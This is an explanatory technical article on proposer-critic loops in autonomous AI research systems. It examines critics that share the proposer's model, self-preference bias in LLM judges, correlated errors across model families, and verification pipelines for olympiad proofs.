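# Proposer-critic loops with isomorphic critic agents in autonomous AI scientists

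## How a proposer-critic loop works and what makes a critic isomorphic

In a proposer-critic loop, one AI agent, the proposer, produces a piece of work and another, the critic, judges it. The work may be a hypothesis, a proof, a plan for an experiment, a program or a whole paper. The critic returns a verdict, comments or both, and the proposer revises. This repeats until the critic accepts the work or the loop reaches its limit on rounds. Developers build such loops into "AI scientists", systems that carry out parts of scientific research with little human direction. Often both agents are the same language model, called separately with somewhat different instructions.

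A language model is a program that continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Software draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats, so two runs on the same input can differ. A setting called temperature controls how much they differ, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token. The input text is called the prompt. The context is all the text available to the model at a given moment, including instructions, files and its own earlier output. Each new call starts with an empty context unless the program copies something in. An agent is a language model inside a program that acts on its output, for instance by running code or calling another agent. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "autonomous research agent" for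 a system that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage.

### One loop, step by step

The simplest version needs one model and three prompts. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, set it out in essentially this form:

```
candidate = model(PROPOSE, task)
repeat up to BUDGET times:
    verdict, comments = model(CRITICISE, task, candidate)
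    if verdict is ACCEPT:
        return candidate
    candidate = model(REVISE, task, candidate, comments)
return candidate        # budget spent, last version unjudged
```

In an invented example, a system receives growth records for 40 tomato plants, 20 under white lamps and 20 under blue. The white group grew 10 centimetres on average and the blue group 12. In the first round, the proposer claims that blue light makes tomatoes grow 25 per cent more. The critic sees the records and the claim, but not the proposer's working. It rejects the claim because 12 is only 20 per cent more than 10, and because all the plants belong to one variety, so "tomatoes" is too broad. The proposer now claims that blue light raised growth by 20 per cent in this variety. In the second round, the critic redoes the arithmetic, finds the scope acceptable and accepts the claim, which the program files as checked.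 The records also list each plant's shelf, but neither agent mentioned that every blue-lit plant stood on the shelf above the radiator, so heat could explain the extra growth.

Existing systems implement the loop differently. Self-Refine includes all earlier drafts and comments in the revision prompt so that the model can avoid repeating mistakes, and it runs for at most four rounds. The critic in *SciDER* (2026), a system for data-centred research, returns PASS or REVISE together with a confidence score and a written repair instruction for each of three aspects of the work. The loop ends at PASS or, by default, after two retries, a limit meant to prevent endless rejection. The AI Scientist, an end-to-end system from 2024, also limits repetition at several stages. According to the survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025), it allows up to four further attempts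 when an experiment fails and gives its automated paper reviewer five rounds of reflection.

### What makes a critic isomorphic

In mathematics two structures are isomorphic if they match part for part. Here the word is a descriptive label, not an established term, for a critic that matches its proposer in two respects and differs only in its role. One is the model class: both agents run on the same trained model, with the same weights (the numbers that training has fixed). The other is the prompt schema, the fixed frame of instructions, inputs and required output into which the program inserts a role and a task:

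```
You are the {role}.
Task: {task}
Material: {data, candidate, earlier comments}
Return: {required fields}
```

*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) describes a system that builds models of human cognition and includes a working critic prompt. The prompt opens with a role, forbids the critic to propose a model of its own, prescribes a method, and ends with an inserted section that names the model under criticism, its code file, the data and the place for the output. The method requires the critic to devise test statistics, compute them on the human responses and on data simulated from the model, and report only significant discrepancies.

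Papers on same-model critics speak of self-verification or self-critique. Eze (2026), in *Beyond Self-Critique*, applies "symmetric" to a debate whose two sides share identical prompt structures, and points out that a prompt can set two roles against each other while the weights stay as they are. Between full identity and independence lie several grades:

| Critic | What it shares with the proposer | Where a different verdict can come from |
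|---|---|---|
| Same weights, same prompt | Everything except the random draws | Chance |
| Same weights, opposed role | Weights, and usually the schema | Chance and instructions |
| Same family, another size or version | Much of the training data or method | Also capability and details of training |
| Another family | Possibly some training text | Also a different developer's data and methods |
| External check | Nothing that a model writes | A program run, a measurement, a formal proof checker |

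The label "isomorphic" fits a critic that shares the proposer's weights and prompt, and also one that differs only in the prompt line that gives it an opposing role. Ding and colleagues similarly rank verification signals, from sound formal verifiers at the top to a model's opinion at the bottom. They name FunSearch, which accepts a proposed program only after an evaluator has run it, among the clearest successes of built-in checking.

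Two agents can share more than weights and prompts. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of independence. A reviewer may not see the conversation that produced the work (context), have no memory of earlier reviews (time), be outside the producer's chain of command (structure), or be a different model. An isomorphic critic can have all of these except the last.

Designers have practical reasons to use the same model as proposer and critic. They have only one system to run and pay for, and it needs no extra training. The critic's comments arrive in the format that the proposer's prompt expects. The critic is also as capable as the proposer, while a cheaper model may not be. Song had other models review 30 pieces of code and text by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lightweight reviewer from another developer, scored below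 Claude reviewing its own work in the same conversation.

### Why a copy might catch an error, and why it might not

The oldest argument for self-criticism is that checking can be easier than producing. Colouring a map-like graph so that no two neighbours share a colour is hard in general, while checking a finished colouring takes one pass over the edges. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) doubt that this argument applies to language models. The argument concerns algorithms, and if a language model does something closer to approximate retrieval, a task's formal difficulty should have little effect on how well the model does. Their test supports this doubt for GPT-4, which rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. The argument may still hold for a model that actually checks every edge, but it doesn't guarantee that a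 given model will do so.

A fresh context is the next ground for hope, because it drops the proposer's commitments. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, isolated this effect by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The measure is a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error)

Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the average shortfall was 64.5 per cent. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80 per cent of errors in the user's text would recover from only about 28 per cent of the same errors in its own. Most of those errors came from outside the model, so the result may overstate how much moving the work into a new call would help. In a test closer to what a critic does, Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them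 as someone else's. The models caught between 4.3 and 10.8 per cent of them.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, found a similarly modest benefit with Claude Opus 4.6 on the same 30 pieces. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of planted errors found. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6 per cent, a single review in the original session 27.1, and a second review in the original session 21.7. The fresh-session review clearly beat the second review, but its lead over the single review could be due to chance (p = 0.26).

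The remaining argument rests on random sampling. If the proposer wrote 25 per cent because of an unlucky draw, that is a random slip, and a second sample will probably get 20. The radiator example is different. If the model habitually overlooks a shelf column, a copy of it will too. Such shared errors are the main reason an isomorphic critic might fail.

A small calculation separates the two. Let p be the chance that one sample from the model gets a given question wrong. Two separate samples then both fail with chance p², and over many questions

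average of p² = (average of p)² + variance of p

Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 questions twice, with an average error rate of 10 per cent. If every question carries the same 10 per cent risk, the variance is zero and both samples fail on about 10 questions. If the model always fails on 100 of the questions and never on the others, both samples fail on all 100 and the second adds nothing. The error rate alone does not distinguish these cases. The formula is only a guide, because a critic usually reads the candidate rather than solving the problem anew, but it shows that same-model checking loses value as mistakes concentrate on particular questions.

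*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) gives an example of a shared error. A model was asked how many turns a circle makes when it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. The correct answer is four, because the trip around adds one turn to the three given by the ratio of the circumferences. The model gave the tempting answer of three and, when told to reflect on it, confirmed that it had used the correct formula. The paper calls this "degeneration of thought", meaning that a model that has settled on an answer produces no new ideas by reflecting on it. A copy of the model instructed to disagree found the correct answer.

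On 200 such trick questions, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0 per cent alone, 27.5 per cent with reflection and 37.0 per cent with opposing debaters and a judge. The experiments ran at temperature zero, which suggests that the second view came more from the changed instruction than from random sampling. GPT-4 alone scored 51.0 per cent, so debate closed only part of the gap between the two models.

Comparing the errors found in repeated reviews gives an estimate of how far critics share blind spots. In Song's cross-model experiment, the errors found by two sessions of one model overlapped by 52.2 per cent (errors that both found, divided by errors that at least one found), compared with 37 to 46 per cent for sessions of different models. Reviews by the same model therefore differ considerably by chance, and reviews by different models are still far from independent. One Claude review plus one GPT-5.4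 review located 56.7 per cent of the planted errors, against 42.7 per cent for two Claude reviews. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. Song also cites an analysis of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues (2025), which found that when two models both erred on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. A critic also approves a larger share of wrong answers when it is similar to the proposer.

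### The first experiments, 2023 and 2024

Self-Refine, which made the loop popular, tested it on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points. The gains were largest in tasks where quality is a matter of preference or coverage. GPT-4's dialogue replies won 25.4 per cent of comparisons before refinement and 74.6 per cent after. The content of the criticism mattered in some tasks. When ChatGPT rewrote texts to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and zero with none. The loop had almost no effect in mathematics, where GPT-4's score rose from 92.9 to 93.1 per cent and ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94 per cent of cases. The gain rose above five points when an outside signal indicated that an answer was wrong.

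*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested debate among three copies of ChatGPT with identical prompts. Each copy answered alone, then read the others' answers and updated its own, for two rounds. Every copy was both proposer and critic, which makes this the closest early case to a critic fully identical to its proposer. Accuracy rose from 67.0 to 81.8 per cent in arithmetic and from 77.0 to 85.0 per cent on grade-school word problems, while a majority vote among the copies reached 69.0 and 81.0 per cent on the same tasks. In some cases all three copies began with a wrong answer and ended with the right one, which a vote could not have achieved. The copies were also somewhat "agreeable", and prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

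Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that several reported gains from self-correction depended on how researchers had run the comparison. Some earlier experiments had used the correct answer to decide when to stop, which protects every right answer from revision. With that help, GPT-4 rose from 95.5 to 97.5 per cent on grade-school problems. Without it, a setting the paper calls intrinsic self-correction, accuracy fell to 91.5 per cent after one round and 89.0 after two. GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent on a test of common sense, where the wrong options are plausible enough that a model may switch to one when its answer is questioned.

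They also compared debate with voting on the full set of word problems. With nine responses each, debate scored 83.0 and voting 88.2. One Self-Refine task is to write a sentence using a long list of given words. When they put the full requirements into the first prompt, a single attempt scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. In that task, at least, the critic had been supplying instructions that the proposer should have had from the start.

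Stechly and colleagues ran the loop for up to 15 rounds on problems that a conventional program can check with certainty. GPT-4 was first both proposer and critic, and then such a program replaced it as critic. The figures show the percentage solved out of 100 problems. The task in Blocksworld is to plan how to rearrange stacked blocks, and its "mystery" version disguises the names of objects and actions.

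| Problem | One attempt | GPT-4 as its own critic | Sound checker, "wrong" as only comment | Sound checker, up to 25 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 (arithmetic puzzle) | 5 | 3 | 36 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 14 |

Self-criticism helped in Blocksworld but hurt elsewhere, mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers and the loop moved on to worse ones. The last column shows results without criticism, where the model answered the same question repeatedly until the checker accepted an answer. On these problems, most of the benefit came from many guesses and a reliable checker, and little came from the critic's comments.

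Those results describe the models of 2023. Self-correction depends partly on training, which has changed since then. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in training sets. The typical example contained none in older instruction data, but in two large collections of text from reasoning models it contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Adding "Wait" after an error reduced the older models' blind spot by 89.3 per cent.

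Over-rejection persists, however. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) compares reviewers in a pipeline where one model answers, a reviewer accepts or rejects the answer, and the first model revises rejected answers. Self-review detected errors at the highest rate of any condition, but it also rejected 35 per cent of the correct answers and did not significantly improve accuracy. A reviewer from another model family detected fewer errors but produced the only significant gain in accuracy. Of its rejections, 43 per cent led to a repair, compared with 15 per cent for self-review. The answering model limited the damage from self-review by leaving 15 of the 18 wrongly rejected answers unchanged, but the three it changed all became wrong.

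## Thirty-seven models checking one another's answers

In many AI scientists, the critic is the last check for wrong results before the final report. None of the 22 runnable language-model systems that Ding and colleagues examined in full demonstrated an externally validated check inside its research loop. A designer therefore needs to know how often a critic approves wrong answers, and whether a different model would approve fewer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues measured both in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) by having 37 models judge one another's answers to questions with known solutions.

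All 37 are open models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 lines, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Sixteen are base models, which have only learned to continue text. The other 21 were also post-trained to follow instructions and, in the newer lines, to reason at length before answering. Base and post-trained models count as separate families, making seven in all. Three of the nine benchmarks are generated puzzles: Sudoku grids with 12 blanks, logical formulas to satisfy, and products of four-by-four matrices. Two contain mathematics problems, from school exercises to the American AIME contest, and four contain questions on common sense, natural science and social science.

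Each critic received a question, an answer and a prompt that cast it as a teacher evaluating a student. It reasoned in writing and ended with "correct" or "incorrect". In self-verification, a model judged its own answers, so the proposer and critic shared weights but had different roles. In intra-family verification, it judged answers from models of other sizes in its own family, and in cross-family verification, it judged answers from models in other families. Proposers never saw the verdicts, so the experiment tests the loop's judging step but not revision.

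### Acceptance rates, precision and verifier gain

Three numbers describe a proposer and its critic. Let a be the proposer's accuracy, t the true acceptance rate (the share of correct answers that the critic accepts) and f the false acceptance rate (the share of wrong answers that it accepts). Of all answers, a fraction a·t is correct and accepted, and a fraction (1 − a)·f is wrong and accepted. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and verifier gain is the improvement over the proposer alone:

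precision = a·t ÷ (a·t + (1 − a)·f)

verifier gain = precision − a

The critic's accuracy would be a poor substitute for its gain. If a proposer is right 95 per cent of the time, a critic that accepts every answer is also right 95 per cent of the time, but its gain is zero.

Precision also limits the accuracy of a simple loop that discards every rejected answer and asks the proposer for a new one. If the critic rejects an answer with probability r, the loop ends with a correct answer at the first attempt with probability a·t, at the second with r·a·t, at the third with r²·a·t, and so on. These terms add up to a·t ÷ (1 − r). Since 1 − r is the chance of acceptance, a·t + (1 − a)·f, the sum equals the precision. More attempts cannot raise accuracy above the precision, because the loop also stops when the critic accepts a wrong answer.

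Suppose the proposer is right 60 per cent of the time and the critic accepts 90 per cent of correct answers. The table shows what happens to 100 answers under different critics.

| Critic | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critic, false acceptance 0.3 | 54 | 12 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| One critic, false acceptance 0.7 | 54 | 28 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
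| Three independent critics at 0.3, all must accept | 43.7 | 1.1 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| Three fully correlated critics at 0.3, all must accept | 54 | 12 | 0.82 | 0.22 |

A critic that accepts most wrong answers adds almost nothing, even if it reliably accepts correct ones. If critics err independently, requiring three of them to accept an answer removes nearly all the wrong answers, but also some correct ones. If the three always give the same verdict, the extra two have no effect.

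The resampling argument assumes that the proposer is equally likely to solve every question. If it instead always solves 60 of 100 questions and never solves the other 40, resampling until the critic accepts an answer leaves accuracy at 60 per cent, because every answer accepted on those 40 is wrong. The critic still helps if the system may leave questions unanswered, because 82 per cent of the answers it accepts in the first round are correct. Verifier gain is therefore a more reliable guide to the benefit of filtering results than to the benefit of retrying problems the proposer cannot solve.

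Lu and colleagues tested the measure by actually resampling answers with 12 models in all 144 pairings, with up to ten attempts per question. Predicted and actual gains correlated much more strongly at ten attempts than at three, as expected for a measure of the gain in the limit of many attempts. The measure therefore ranks pairings well, though a correlation doesn't show that it predicts the size of each gain accurately.

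### Who gains from whose verdict

Self-verification produced the smallest gains and cross-family verification the largest. Intra-family verification helped stronger models somewhat more than self-verification did. Models that solved more problems were more accurate critics overall, but their false acceptance rate rose when they judged their own answers or those of their family, and fell slightly when they judged other families. So better solvers gained no more from checking their own answers than weaker ones did.

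Critics also accepted more wrong answers from proposers whose solutions resembled their own. To measure this similarity, the experimenters turned each solution into a list of numbers with a separate text-embedding model, which places texts of similar content near each other, and averaged how close two models' solutions lay. Across families, verifier gain fell as similarity rose. Within families, the gains were too small to show a clear trend. The second measure of similarity was the probability that the critic would assign to the proposer's text. Higher probabilities went with more false acceptance once the analysis allowed for some proposers writing more predictable text.

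Reasoning post-training widened the difference between self-verification and cross-family verification. It raised average problem-solving accuracy by 8.2 per cent for Qwen2.5 and 35.4 per cent for Qwen3. In both lines, it also raised the false acceptance rate in self-verification and lowered the gain from it, but made the models more useful as critics of other families.

Some of this follows from arithmetic, since a more accurate proposer leaves less room for improvement. With the acceptance rates in the first row of the table and a proposer that is right 90 per cent of the time, precision is 0.96, a gain of only 0.06. Post-training reduces the possible gain by improving the proposer. A strong model that judges itself is also always paired with a strong proposer, while its cross-family average includes weak proposers with many errors to filter out. However, this arithmetic cannot explain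 the higher false acceptance rate, because that rate is measured only on wrong answers.

Some of the "cross-family" pairs are also related, because three of the four post-trained families descend from Qwen. The four DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its larger R1 model. If this shared ancestry biases the comparison, it probably makes the benefit of an unrelated critic look smaller than it is.

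Gains were also higher on Sudoku, logical formulas and both mathematics sets than on common sense, natural science and social science. A critic can check a finished Sudoku row by row, but to judge a factual claim it needs much the same knowledge as the proposer. Gains were also low on matrix products, where the straightforward check is to redo the multiplication. These results give some support to the argument that checking an answer can be easier than producing one, which the early experiments with GPT-4 had put in doubt. Much of what an AI scientist claims, such as that a mechanism is plausible or a finding is new, is more like the factual questions than the puzzles.

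### Whether strong models leave a critic anything to find

Self-verification may also bring low gains because a reasoning model often stops in the middle of a solution to check its work, which may leave little useful checking for a separate critic to do. Lu and colleagues searched the proposers' solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96 per cent of Qwen3's solutions and 73 per cent of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2 per cent for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These two older lines were also the ones that still gained something from self-verification. This may explain why *Mind the Gap* (2025), an earlier study of base models, found that the benefit of self-verification grew with training compute.

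The keyword count is weak evidence on its own. A model can write "wait" without checking anything, and the comparison covers only four families, which differ in many other ways. Still, the explanation is plausible and consistent with shared errors. For example, a proposer might make 40 mistakes in 100 answers and be able to detect 28 of them by checking its work. If it already does this while solving, only the 12 mistakes it cannot detect remain. A copy of the model then accepts all 12, so it has a high false acceptance rate and provides no gain. A critic that misses different kinds of mistakes could still catch some of them.

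Self-checking during the solution would therefore remove many of the careless errors and leave mostly systematic ones. Switching off the reasoning phase in the same model and measuring the false acceptance rate again could separate the two effects. Comparing base and post-trained models comes close, but post-training also changes much else.

The study is also limited to non-proprietary models with at most 72 billion parameters. Its critics each give one verdict on a short question with a known answer, without exchanging comments or running code. Closeness in an embedding space is only a proxy for similar reasoning, since two solutions can share vocabulary and format but make errors in different places.

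### Why a model might prefer its own mistakes

Language models that judge other models' output can have a related weakness called self-preference, the tendency to rate one's own text higher than its quality warrants. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) measured it on a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people had chosen the better of two replies. GPT-4 as judge agreed with people 94.5 per cent of the time when they preferred its own reply, but only 42.5 per cent of the time when they preferred the other. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models tested, three of which slightly undervalued their own replies.

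Their explanation is predictability. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, and it is low when the model assigns high probabilities to the text's tokens. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model. Most of the judges tested favoured low-perplexity replies more strongly than people did, and about equally whether or not the judge had written them. If this explanation is right, a copy of the proposer would approve a wrong answer because it reads like something the copy would have written. This part of the analysis excluded GPT-4 because its perplexity values were not available.

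Later work finds a smaller role for predictability. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which compares judgments of answers in different languages, reports correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after controlling for the quality of the material and the severity of each judge, but labels still changed the scores. In one set of results, judges gave their own work an average of 5.16 points when it was labeled as their own and 4.60 when it was labeled as another model's. Work by others received 5.09 and 4.52 under the same two labels. Familiarity cannot explain a change in score when the text stays the same. A proposer-critic loop can easily avoid this label effect by leaving the author's identity out of the critic's prompt.

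Self-preference also appears in judgements that do not depend on taste. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether outputs met criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a given test. They divided each judge's false acceptance rate on its own output by its rate on the output of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On 5,685 coding tests the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6.0 for the open model GPT-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.0 for Gemma 3 27B. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97 per cent of its verdicts correct, so its high ratio partly reflects how few wrong results it accepted from others. On the instruction-following criteria, most ratios were only slightly above 1. A judge's ability to recognise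 its own output explained more of the pattern than perplexity, which explained little.

Another explanation concerns the difficulty of the questions. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave judges pairs of answers to mathematics problems, factual questions and coding tasks. Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest solver among the judges, preferred its own answer in 55 per cent of the mathematics comparisons. When it did so and exactly one of the two answers was correct, its own was the correct one about 97 per cent of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was correct, it still chose its own 86 per cent of the time. Stronger models made fewer errors but were more likely to prefer their own wrong answers to correct ones.

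That could be because the judge favours its own text, or because it cannot solve the problem and so cannot recognise the right answer. To tell these apart, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, kept the question and the better answer but replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. If the judge favours the replacement just as much, authorship does not explain the preference. In a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average preference of 33.5 per cent, and other models' wrong answers 7.6 points more. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, the judges' uncertainty on hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6 per cent of measured self-preference. The remainder was not statistically significant in half of the experiments, although some models, such as Gemma 2 9B, still showed a sizeable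 bias.

Pombal and colleagues had also considered difficulty, sorting code into four groups by how accurately all 12 judges assessed it. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the groups. But average difficulty doesn't identify the problems that are hard for GPT-5 in particular, as the replacement test does. Both results may hold. Some models may really prefer their own work, while questions that are too hard for both the proposer and the judge may have a larger effect.

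If authorship caused the problem, hiding the author or paraphrasing the text would help. Neither will help if the critic approves an error because it would have made the same one. In that case, the critic needs knowledge or a test that the proposer lacked. Longer reasoning before the verdict might help even without these. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of this after adding their control.

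### Mistakes that different families share

A critic from another model family can catch an error only if that family does not tend to make it too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models share errors on two public leaderboards. On one, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choice among the wrong options. On the other, which had 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models with the same developer or underlying architecture gave the same wrong answer more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. When a model graded others by comparing their answers with its own, it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked every shared mistake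 as correct.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar overlap on questions about Colombian law, where models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data barely changed the average correlation. Forecasting is perhaps the closest of these tasks to proposing a hypothesis, since nobody knows the answer in advance.

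A critic that only chooses among models' answers cannot help when all of them are wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model was wrong on 5.2 per cent of 330 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, so a system that selects one of their answers, by vote or by a critic's verdict, can reach at most 94.8 per cent accuracy. The 5.2 per cent figure rests on 17 problems, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.0 to 8.1 per cent, and a faulty answer key would produce the same pattern. All the models failed on 12.7 per cent of graduate-level science questions when they had to write out answers instead of choosing from a list. These limits do not apply when a critic's comments lead the proposer to an answer that no model had given.

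Correlations between pairs of models can hide such joint failures. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of question. Three critics all fail on one kind, and a different one fails alone on each of the others. Each critic fails on half of the questions, and any two fail together on a quarter, as they would if they were independent. All three also fail together on a quarter, whereas three independent critics would do so on an eighth. In Chen's data, pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.3 per cent of the mathematics problems, less than half the actual share. A team that wants to know what a group of critics will miss has to count joint failures directly.

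### What a mixed jury adds

A common response to one biased judge is a jury of several models that votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, assembled nine judges from seven families and gave them 1,000 items from each of three tests. On two of the tests the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and on the third to choose the more plausible explanation of an event. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the right answer. The number of independent votes that a jury is worth follows from its size k and the average correlation φ between its members' errors:

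effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1 per cent of items, while independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The best single judge did about as well as the jury on one test and beat it on the other two, once by 6.5 points.

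The ambiguity of such language tasks, on which people also disagree, does not fully explain this result, because the jury was still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80 per cent of annotators gave the same answer. On a separate set of 1,000 comparisons with fixed right answers, it was worth 1.99. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason in writing first made their errors more alike and the jury slightly less accurate. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items. A jury can still protect a designer who has no labelled data, and so does not know which model is best, from picking a poor judge.

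Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation may buy so little. If two critics have false acceptance rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors on wrong claims have correlation ρ, then

chance that both accept a wrong claim = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. Across 15 open models with up to 405 billion parameters, pairing models from different families reduced the second term but hardly changed the total. The comparison used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a true-or-false verdict from a model's internal state. In the table below, the first three rows show how strongly errors correlated in Chen's and Kohli's data, and the last four show the results from two kinds of probe.

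| Measurement | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, error correlation, several subjects | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, error correlation, harder test | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli, error correlation, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, error correlation, first probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, error correlation, second probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, both accept a false claim, first probe | 9.8% | 8.9% |
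| Gorbett and colleagues, both accept a false claim, second probe | 8.4% | 8.9% |

In the earlier worked example, two critics each have true acceptance 0.9 and false acceptance 0.3, and both must accept an answer. If their errors are equally correlated on right and wrong answers, precision is 0.93 when they are independent and 0.88 at a correlation of 0.36. Lowering the correlation to 0.26, as a switch of model family does, raises precision from 0.88 to 0.90. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and cutting each critic's false acceptance rate to 0.25 raises it to 0.91, so modestly improving the critics helps slightly more here than changing family. Pombal and colleagues found something similar with a jury drawn from five families. The jury reduced self-preference without removing it, and including good judges contributed more than the variety of families.

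These results are compatible with the advantage of cross-family verification that Lu and colleagues measured, because the second model had a different task in each experiment. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, a critic judged answers written by a particular proposer, and a copy of that proposer was the weakest choice of critic. Gorbett and colleagues had two models judge fixed claims that neither had written, without reasoning first. Replacing a copy with a model from another family can therefore be worthwhile, even though adding a second such model to the jury helps little. The benefit will depend on how good the outside model is and whether it has information that the proposer lacks.

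Communication within a jury can make its verdict less reliable. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, compared agents that voted separately with agents that first saw others' answers. On a test built around popular misconceptions, agents that passed answers along a chain converged on wrong ones, so the share of votes overstated how reliable the result was. When agents voted separately on school mathematics, wrong answers scattered, so the share of votes understated how reliable a narrow lead was. A jury's members should at least record their verdicts before they read one another's.

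Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues presented models with each claim and its opposite, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. Two models that each accept both statements must share an error. After a correction for the models' general tendency to say yes, this test exposed 30 to 78 per cent of the false claims that both models had accepted in their direct answers, depending on the dataset. The rest were consistent mistakes, in which at least one model accepted the false statement and rejected the true one. The verdicts alone cannot distinguish these from correct answers.

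## Aletheia: one model that writes, checks and revises proofs

Same-model critics have their best record in mathematics. Lu and colleagues also found higher verifier gains there than on factual questions. Proofs suit critics because each step follows from earlier ones and can be checked separately. The main evidence comes from a public pipeline that solved olympiad problems in 2025 and from Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which uses a similar loop on research problems. In both, the proposer and critic share a model but have quite different instructions, so they are not fully isomorphic.

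### An olympiad solver that grades its own proofs

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems over two days and expects a full proof for each. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, ran one model through six steps:

1. The model writes a solution. Its prompt puts rigour above the final answer and tells it to present partial results if it cannot finish.
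2. The model reviews and improves its draft.
3. The same model, now prompted as an olympiad grader, checks the solution step by step and writes a bug report. The prompt forbids it to repair anything.
4. Optionally, the model rereads the report and deletes complaints that are not real.
5. The model revises the solution and returns it to step 3.
6. The program accepts the solution or gives up.

The grader sorts flaws in a proof into two kinds. A critical error breaks the argument, as when a proof deduces A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D. The grader then skips everything that depends on that step but still checks the independent parts. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks a full argument. The grader assumes the step is true and continues, so that one report can cover the whole proof. If the proposer disagrees with a reported flaw, its prompt encourages it to rewrite the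 passage more clearly.

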